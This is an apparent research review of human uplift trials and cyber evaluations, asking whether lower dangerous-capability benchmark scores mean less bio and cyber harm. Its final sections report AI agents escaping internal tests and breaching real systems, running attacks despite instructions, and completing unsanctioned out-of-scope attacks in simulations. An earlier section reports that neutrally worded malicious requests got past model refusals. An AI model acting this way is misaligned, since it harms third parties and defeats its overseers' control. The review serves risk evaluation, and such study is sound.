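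Critics of the argument about tacit knowledge point out that many people already have basic laboratory skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone, because most of those students had teachers, and the argument about tacit knowledge is that a lone attacker would not.

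The Active Site trial is more useful on this point because its participants received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive to the required standard. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find this hard, because it depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Motivated students could therefore learn one supposedly tacit skill from online resources such as YouTube. Success rates for cloning and virus production were below 20% in both groups, but the reanalysis shows that many of the cloning failures, at least in the group with models, began with a wrong choice at the planning stage.

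On balance, the trial seems to favour Jia and colleagues on basic technique but to leave the rest open, because the participants made an easy, harmless virus in a laboratory that somebody else had set up. The two sides mainly disagree about whether making a dangerous virus requires judgement that takes years to develop, and evidence of students growing cells can't settle that.

If novices can learn the practical skills in a few months, more of the difficulty lies in choosing a workable plan and correcting mistakes, which is where a model's knowledge could make the difference. So the weaker a barrier tacit knowledge is, the more reason there is to care about the model's score, provided that novices can't learn what the model knows elsewhere.

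### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, published slightly earlier as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model older than most of those in the Active Site trial. The three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein.

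On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the total with the model rose to four. The paper gives the total without it as three, but the successes it describes add up to only two.

An expert also stepped in when participants got stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt, so the success rates don't show what novices can do unaided. This help was sensible in a pilot meant to find out where people run into trouble. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical conclusions. They also found the task too easy to reveal much uplift, since people without the model could mostly manage it.

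The study's observations are more informative than its counts. In early tryouts, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users then complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed the work down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the study, argues that a confident error like the red button does more harm at the bench than on a test, because it can waste hours and tempt a beginner to improvise unsafely.

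Romero-Severson and colleagues consider skill, rather than knowledge, to be the main barrier for an untrained person. The red button doesn't fully fit that view, because the problem there was a wrong instruction rather than the volunteers' manual skill. Anyone who knew the machine would have ignored that instruction.

### Would newer models do better?

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and that the newer models cope much better with badly written prompts. If so, novices using newer models should get fewer wrong answers and need less skill to get the right ones. SecureBio and RAND therefore expect that future trials could find more uplift.

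That expectation fits a wider pattern. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as significantly weaker. The expired findings were mostly failures of ability that newer models had overcome, and choosing the wrong piece of DNA is that sort of failure. But a better model doesn't automatically make a beginner better in the laboratory, because mistakes such as contaminating a culture depend partly on the beginner.

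Test makers are trying to make their tests more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real experiments, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). Models have to work with microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. Such a test could show whether a model can interpret a novice's photographs, but not whether the novice will think to take them or will carry out the model's advice correctly.

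Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models yet. Repeating the Active Site trial with these models would help to decide between the explanations. If bad advice was the main obstacle to cloning, the success rate among people with models should rise from 16% towards a third. If it stays near 16% even though the models now choose the right parts, either the main obstacle was the laboratory work itself or novices are still not asking the models for advice.

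## What do uplift trials on planning tasks and with experts show?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so in most uplift studies participants only write answers or plans. Some participants use a model and others don't, and the results are graded against an answer key or by a panel of experts. These tasks resemble the benchmarks whose scores developers lower, so if benchmark scores predict uplift on any kind of task, they should predict it on these.

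### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer. Ten of the novices, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the sets, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, each either with models or without.

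People in the model condition could consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. These models are from about the same generation as those in the Active Site laboratory trial. In the other condition, people could search the internet but had to avoid AI summaries. They had at least an hour and a half per question, and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

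Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect. However, the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

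Novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where models raised the novices' score from 5% to 28%. Experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 33% to the novices' 25%. The comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models. Experts with the same models and 90 minutes might have done far better than either group.

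The sample is also smaller than it appears, because ten people answered all the questions in six of the eight sets. Their habits could have influenced the result considerably. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

The models didn't help on one task set, a long virology design exercise. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read for the answer rather than search for it. Novices who have the right paper may need less help from a model, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well once they had the relevant abstract.

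Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model coded the participants' notes, and participants may have met obstacles they didn't mention. The same coding found mentions of model refusals in the notes of 22% of participants *without* models, so it was probably noisy.

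### A model's score is not its user's score

Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

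The novices achieved only about half of what the models could do on the molecular biology test, but all of it on the pathogen test. So the share of a model's performance that its users can achieve varies, even among multiple-choice biology tests.

One likely reason for the losses is that novices can't tell good answers from bad ones. Of the participants with models, 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who checks the answers of a much more accurate model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants with models were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they were 100% confident.

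Suppose a novice would get 5% of questions right alone, but uses a model that gets 50% right and adopts its answer on a random half of the questions. The novice scores 27.5%, which falls to 17.5% if the developer lowers the model's score to 30%. The novice loses 10 points and the model 20, but the proportional losses are similar, at 36% and 40%. A novice who always adopted the model's answer would lose the full 20 points. Lowering the model's score therefore removes more help, in absolute terms, from people who have learned to rely on the model.

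Humanity's Last Exam appears to be an exception, since novices with models outscored even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. However, the novices attempted only 18 of its questions, and a score of 27.8% would mean five right answers. The researchers also stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants found its questions posted online.

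### Two trials from 2024

Earlier planning trials found much less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best known. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25.

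Both trials are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and its trial, with 15 teams, could have detected only a very large effect. The gap between experts and students in OpenAI's trial may be due to chance, but it fits the argument that people with training benefit first.

### Anthropic's trials

Most of the later evidence from developers comes from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The company publishes its results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models.

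#### Novices and Claude Opus 4

To evaluate Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

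Anthropic had decided in advance that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result for Opus 4 was below both thresholds, but close enough to the lower one that Anthropic couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help, and it released the model with stricter protections. No result could have reached the upper threshold, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times higher. A ratio of scores is therefore a poor measure of uplift, since it depends heavily on how well the control group does.

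#### Biologists and a harder task

Later trials gave people with PhD-level training in biology a harder task, writing a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported that the ten biologists with that model scored 0.668 out of 1 on average, 1.97 times the average of the 11-person control group. In earlier rounds, the uplift was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

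In the Mythos Preview trial, 12 biologists used the new model, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Each had 16 hours. According to a secondary account, the average score was 0.64 with Mythos Preview, about 1.7 times the 0.37 with the internet alone. Anthropic puts more weight on critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. The rubric had 18 places where one could occur. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two, and nobody produced a complete one.

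Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. With so few runs, the difference from 4.3 means little, but a trained biologist doesn't seem to have added much to what the model could do alone. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with novices.

#### Why a better plan may still fail

One critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, so a plan that scores 64% doesn't have a 64% chance of working. Suppose, for illustration, that the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely. An average of 8.4 failures per protocol, the figure for biologists with Opus 4, would give a flawless protocol about once in 76,000 attempts. An average of 4.3 would give one about once in 140 attempts, more than 500 times as often, but each protocol would still probably fail. If the average fell to 1.8, about 15% of protocols would be flawless.

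Real failures are not independent, and an attacker who noticed an error when a step went wrong might be able to correct it. But Anthropic stresses that carrying out this kind of work is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

Anthropic set a threshold of 1.8 for the Mythos Preview trial, and an average below it would have counted as a notable capability. For the Opus 4.5 trial, the company had registered a threshold of 4.5 as an important signal, and Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have fallen below it. Anthropic had warned that the earlier threshold was very conservative and might change, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. That is a fair reason to change it, but outsiders can learn less from a threshold if the developer moves it between models.

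#### Experts and mixed teams

In a separate Anthropic trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe of their own devising. The outside graders judged no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model often elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without objecting. Specialists in virology or weapons defence, by contrast, consistently arrived at largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic assumes that such specialists could find a feasible route without the model, so it asked them how much the model had helped. They typically said it saved meaningful time, and none gave it the top rating, for rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert.

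Several specialists said the model seemed most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this could be an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported trials of Mythos 5, the next model in the line. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, again planned a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but less on acquiring and producing the agent. If production is the bottleneck, the model helped less with the step where help would have mattered most. Every plan had critical gaps. In a smaller chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists with the model showed moderate uplift over three who had only the internet.

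Anthropic was most worried by the result of a harmless exercise about protecting crops from a disease. Three specialists in plant disease and three generalist biologists were each paired with an expert in using language models for 16 hours. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but if all six pairs had been equally good, two generalist pairs would have taken the top two places one time in five.

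### A larger trial with a fixed threshold

Anthropic's groups rarely had more than a dozen people. The trial by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 planners playing the attacker, called "red teams" in the study, and 67 expert graders. For most of the weapon types, the planners had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios in each of the four domains, using an unreleased model or the internet.

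The trial had three arms:

- the crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then revised their plans with it on the second;
- the control group planned without the model and stopped after the first day;
- the treatment group had the model from the start and also stopped after the first day.

*Generative* uplift is the help a model provides in making a plan from scratch, measured by comparing the treatment group with everyone who planned without the model. *Revisionist* uplift is the help it provides in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's two versions. Four to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Technical experts judged the science, and operational experts judged whether the attacker could carry the plan out without being caught.

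Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both conditions had to hold for generative uplift and for revisionist uplift. Only the radiological domain met this standard.

| Domain | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance that the plan reaches delivery | Material uplift |
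|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Each delivery figure is the average for plans made with the model, from whichever of the two expert panels was more pessimistic. For the nuclear scenario, "delivery" means delivery of stolen material.

Experts judged the model's chemical and radiological instructions to be expert-level about equally often, but the instructions made only the radiological plans materially better. Judged only by the quality of the model's output, the two domains would have seemed equally worrying. The chemical planners may have been able to find comparable instructions online, or they may have been unable to use good ones, but the trial doesn't show which.

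Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so revisionist uplift includes both the model's help and the benefit of four more hours' work. This would tend to exaggerate uplift, which makes its absence in biology more convincing.

The 10% rule, by contrast, can miss real uplift because it requires a rise of ten percentage points. In biology, the technical experts put the average chance of delivery at only 7% with the model, so even a rise from zero would have been too small to count. The rule would also have missed a model that tripled the chance from 2% to 6%. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, could still have shown material uplift, but they didn't.

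Amazon then tried to remove the radiological uplift by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating the filter that moderates the model's content. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is more direct evidence that the changes helped than a lower benchmark score would be, because Amazon measured again what people could do with the model. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because the model had been only slightly above the threshold and a small change could have brought it below. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the filter, which a stolen copy of the model would lack.

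### Does uplift rise with benchmark scores?

The Anthropic trials with biologists allow a rough comparison across models, using the Virology Capabilities Test as the benchmark.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | above the experts' 22% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | slightly above Sonnet 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 5.8 |
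| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 4.3 |

Over the whole period, higher benchmark scores went with better protocols, which suggests that the scores are related to what people can write with a model's help. But scores and protocol quality both rise with time and with general improvements in the models, so the pattern doesn't show that lowering the virology score alone would make the protocols worse.

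The conditions also changed between trials. Biologists had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with the later models. The extra time with Opus 4.5 also helped the control group, which is partly why uplift rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 times even though the average score rose by a third. If the secondary figures for Mythos Preview are right, uplift fell to about 1.7 times even as critical failures declined. That fall could easily be due to chance, because the trial had a control group of six.

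When two models' scores are close, the benchmark is an unreliable guide to how much each model helps its users. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 on the virology test, yet biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors. In the novice trial, Sonnet 4 gave more uplift than Sonnet 3.7 (1.70 times versus 1.53) despite a lower virology score. Differences this small between groups of about ten people may be due to chance. Trials of this size therefore could not confirm a developer's claim that a modest drop in a score made its model safer.

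A dangerous-capability score can also stop rising, or even fall, while models continue to improve. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 at its best and Mythos Preview 0.81, though critical failures roughly halved between the two. Mythos 5 then scored 0.77, although nobody had removed any capabilities from it. Anthropic attributes this drop to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the rubric rewards, and does not regard it as a real loss of capability. Deloitte's experts thought Mythos 5 was more capable overall than Mythos Preview and more useful to an attacker.

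Perhaps for this reason, benchmarks now carry less weight in Anthropic's decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, finds that the company bases its judgement mostly on human-run evaluations, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Removing virology facts from a model would not obviously change its performance in any of these three areas.

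Uplift also seems to shrink as the task gets closer to physical work. With models from around mid-2025, novices became about 3.5 times as accurate on test questions and wrote plans that scored 2.5 times as high, but in the Active Site laboratory the best estimate was a 1.42-fold improvement, though there may have been none. The three figures measure different things, so the trend is only suggestive.

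## Does less coding skill mean less cyber harm?

A cyberattack involves no laboratory work, so a model's help doesn't depend on a novice's lab skills. That removes one reason to doubt that a lower score means less harm. Coding is still a hard case because the skill is so general. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) lists several stages of an attack where a model that writes code can help: finding a weakness, writing the program that exploits it, building malware, and moving through a network after a break-in. Many of the individual requests look innocent. Someone who asks how to permanently erase a disk may care about privacy or may be destroying a victim's files.

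Few people need a chatbot's help with hazardous virology, but many use one to write code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that over 70% of developers use AI every day. Selective pruning, or any other treatment that lowers coding ability across the board, would mostly affect these developers.

Lowering a model's coding skill would also affect defenders, who use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Google's Big Sleep project used an AI agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 such flaws. Defenders with a strong model fix 60 of them, and attackers with the same model exploit 30% of the remaining 40, which is 12. With a weaker model, defenders fix only 40, and attackers exploit 20% of the remaining 60, again 12. The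 attackers' success rate has fallen by a third, but the number of exploited flaws hasn't changed. In practice, harm could rise or fall, so a drop in attackers' ability isn't enough to show that harm fell.

### The case against cyber scores

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, researchers at Cisco, object to treating success on a cyber test as direct evidence of risk, because risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could then do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them hit many targets at once, needs little expertise or gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are, and on whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible or lets people attack who couldn't before.

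Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this approach on a simple kind of misuse, asking a chatbot for help with small technical jobs during an attack. They wrote 100 requests in neutral language, such as a question about a bug in a script, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. On openly malicious cyber requests from HarmBench, the same models complied only 8% to 34% of the time, so testing only blunt requests would have made refusals look much more protective than they were. Despite the high compliance, they rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques a little but didn't allow attacks on a much larger scale or let a complete novice carry out a whole attack.

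Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best real-world evidence concerns phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributes to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not what limited phishing. If they are right, taking away free domains reduced phishing more than making chatbots write worse emails would have. They also cite the researcher Cormac Herley, who argues that scammers write unconvincing messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of how convincingly a model writes would not measure how useful it is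 to scammers.

The phishing figures fit this argument but don't prove it. A count of attacks doesn't measure how many people fell for them or how much they lost, and better emails could fool more people even if attackers sent no more of them. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new tools, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge.

The counterargument Lukošiūtė and Swanda take most seriously is that nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will take up. On this view, developers should test widely and treat rising scores as an early warning, even when a skill looks harmless today. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers still have to choose what to work on. The early-warning argument is a good reason to measure cyber skills but a weaker reason to lower the scores. A treatment that only hid a skill from the test would prevent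 the scores from giving that warning.

Another weakness is that the "moderate" rating is a judgement. The paper has no scale for combining the factors, so someone else could look at near-total compliance and call the risk high. The rating also applies to models from 2024. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they would be more worried if anyone could get a model that automates the work that follows a break-in. Models can now do much of that work, at least in simulations.

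### From more code to more software

We have better data on whether coding ability turns into outcomes for ordinary programming than for crime. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise.

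Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Someone still has to review the code, fit it together and launch the product, and these human stages limit the output. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Anything below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. With equal weights on code and human effort, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

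output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

The table holds human effort at 1 and changes only the supply of code.

| Supply of code | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.14 |
| 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 |

Raising the supply of code from 1 to 2.8, a 180% increase, raises output by 24%. If a treatment then halves this plentiful supply, from 2.8 to 1.4, output falls by less than a tenth. Halving a scarce supply, from 1 to 0.5, lowers output by 39%. A skilled programmer can always write code by hand, but a person who can't program gets the whole supply from the model. If attacks work at all like this, weakening a model's coding would hinder unskilled attackers far more than skilled ones.

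A study by He and colleagues followed one software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review. Among 802 developers, pull requests rose by about 12% when a person started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. The number each reviewer had to check doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat.

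The doubling doesn't conflict with the 30% rise in releases. Demirer et al. also found that pull requests more than doubled, and He et al. didn't measure how much finished software the company shipped. Developers in both studies chose when to adopt AI, so neither study can show exactly how large AI's effect was. The company He et al. studied was also unusually well suited to AI tools.

The delay is probably the more useful finding for judging risk. If well-supported professionals need most of a year to get the full benefit from a tool, a few quiet months after a powerful model's release shouldn't reassure anyone much. The study by He and colleagues also couldn't separate the effects of three successive generations of models, so it's unclear whether modest differences in model capability matter less than months of practice.

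These studies can't show how much AI helps attackers. A criminal doesn't need a colleague to approve the code, and a program that only has to work once can be badly written, so attackers may keep more of the gain from faster coding than the developers in these studies did. But attackers also need to get into the target, find somewhere to run the operation and avoid getting caught, and faster coding may do little to help with any of these. Both studies also compared people before and after they adopted AI tools, rather than comparing a model with a weakened version of itself.

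### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures something closer to harm by having a model carry out an attack alone. It built the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The network has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten in May, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version probably was more capable, because it also completed a second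 simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

The simulation leaves out much of what protects a real company. The model starts with access to the network, which has no security staff watching it and no defensive software. The model also isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access.

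The missing alarms matter because retries can offset much of a drop in a model's success rate. If defenders notice the attacker and lock them out after one failed attempt, the attacker can't retry. Weakening a model might therefore do more good where companies already watch their networks well.

#### A better-defended network

AISI later built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's chief executive told The Guardian that he had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older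 GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A success typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

If a weakened model succeeded in one run out of ten at $168 a run, an attacker who could keep trying would pay about $1,700 per success. A large drop in the success rate might therefore not stop a criminal from adopting the model if they expected to steal much more than that.

However, the conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

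The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But its deputy chief technology officer said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

#### Small gaps in scores, large gaps in results

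GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra look much more alike on tests of separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, gives these averages:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

If a developer could turn GPT-6 Astra back into GPT-5.6 Sol, these scores would fall by 6, 15 and 1 points, and successes on Zero Energy from 11 out of 11 to none. So a modest drop in a score can accompany a very large loss of ability, at least when the score was close to the test's ceiling and the real task is long.

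That is encouraging for anyone who wants to lower scores, but a treatment that lowers a model's score by 15 points wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. The two models differ in many ways that these tests don't measure, perhaps including how well they persist when a plan fails. A treatment aimed at the tested skills might leave that persistence intact. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, so its perfect record on AISI's network may be partly due to what the simulation left out.

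Attackers may not have to wait long for a substitute. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Would a change show up in the losses?

It is hard to check directly, without simulations, whether cybercrime does less damage when models get worse at it or more when they improve, because nobody knows the damage precisely. Anterola and colleagues use a 2026 estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti as their baseline. It puts the global cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources: a survey of UK businesses, a survey of US individuals and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes direct losses, the cost of responding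 to attacks and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to price.

The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about 3% of the global estimate. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion as a lower bound because it covers only losses that victims reported to one country's authorities.

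Suppose AI adds 10% to a true total of $500 billion, and a treatment applied to every model removes a fifth of that addition. The treatment saves $10 billion a year, which would justify a lot of research, but it lowers the total by less than 2%. That drop would be too small to detect, because the interval around the estimate is $900 billion wide. Even a perfect count could mislead, because the total includes spending on defence. If companies respond to more capable models by buying more protection, the measured cost rises even when fewer attacks succeed.

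There is little evidence so far on whether attacks or losses have risen with scores. The phishing counts for 2023 suggest no large early effect. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence, much of it from AI companies' own analyses, that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. But they find that there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams and fraud are. More cases of use don't necessarily mean more damage, because an attacker may use a chatbot for work they would have done anyway.

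A rise in reported losses would be hard to attribute to AI, because reporting habits and police action also change. Flat losses would not show that a model's skill is harmless either. If attackers and defenders both became 50% better, losses might stay the same, but taking the skill away from only one side would still change them.

### When no person is attacking

The attackers discussed so far are people who want to cause harm and get help from a model. In several incidents in 2026, however, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, broke into real systems that nobody had meant them to attack. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises the main ones. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal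 cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three organisations' systems during tests that a setup error had left connected to the internet. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own testing.

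These incidents skipped many of the usual steps between a score and harm. No novice had to know what to ask, spot a wrong answer or carry out the instructions, and nobody had to intend the damage. The agent acted on the target directly, so a cyber score may be more closely tied to harm here than it is with human attackers. OpenAI now lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as two separate pathways to severe cyber harm.

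Skill still isn't sufficient. An agent also has to be disposed to attack, meaning that it tends to do so when it gets the chance. For each run in which an agent could do damage:

chance of a harmful attack = chance that the agent attempts one × chance that the attempt succeeds

Training a model to stay within its instructions is meant to reduce the first number, and lowering its cyber score is meant to reduce the second.

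#### Two models in the same simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of OpenAI models in a simulated security test, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The newer, more capable models completed these attacks more often.

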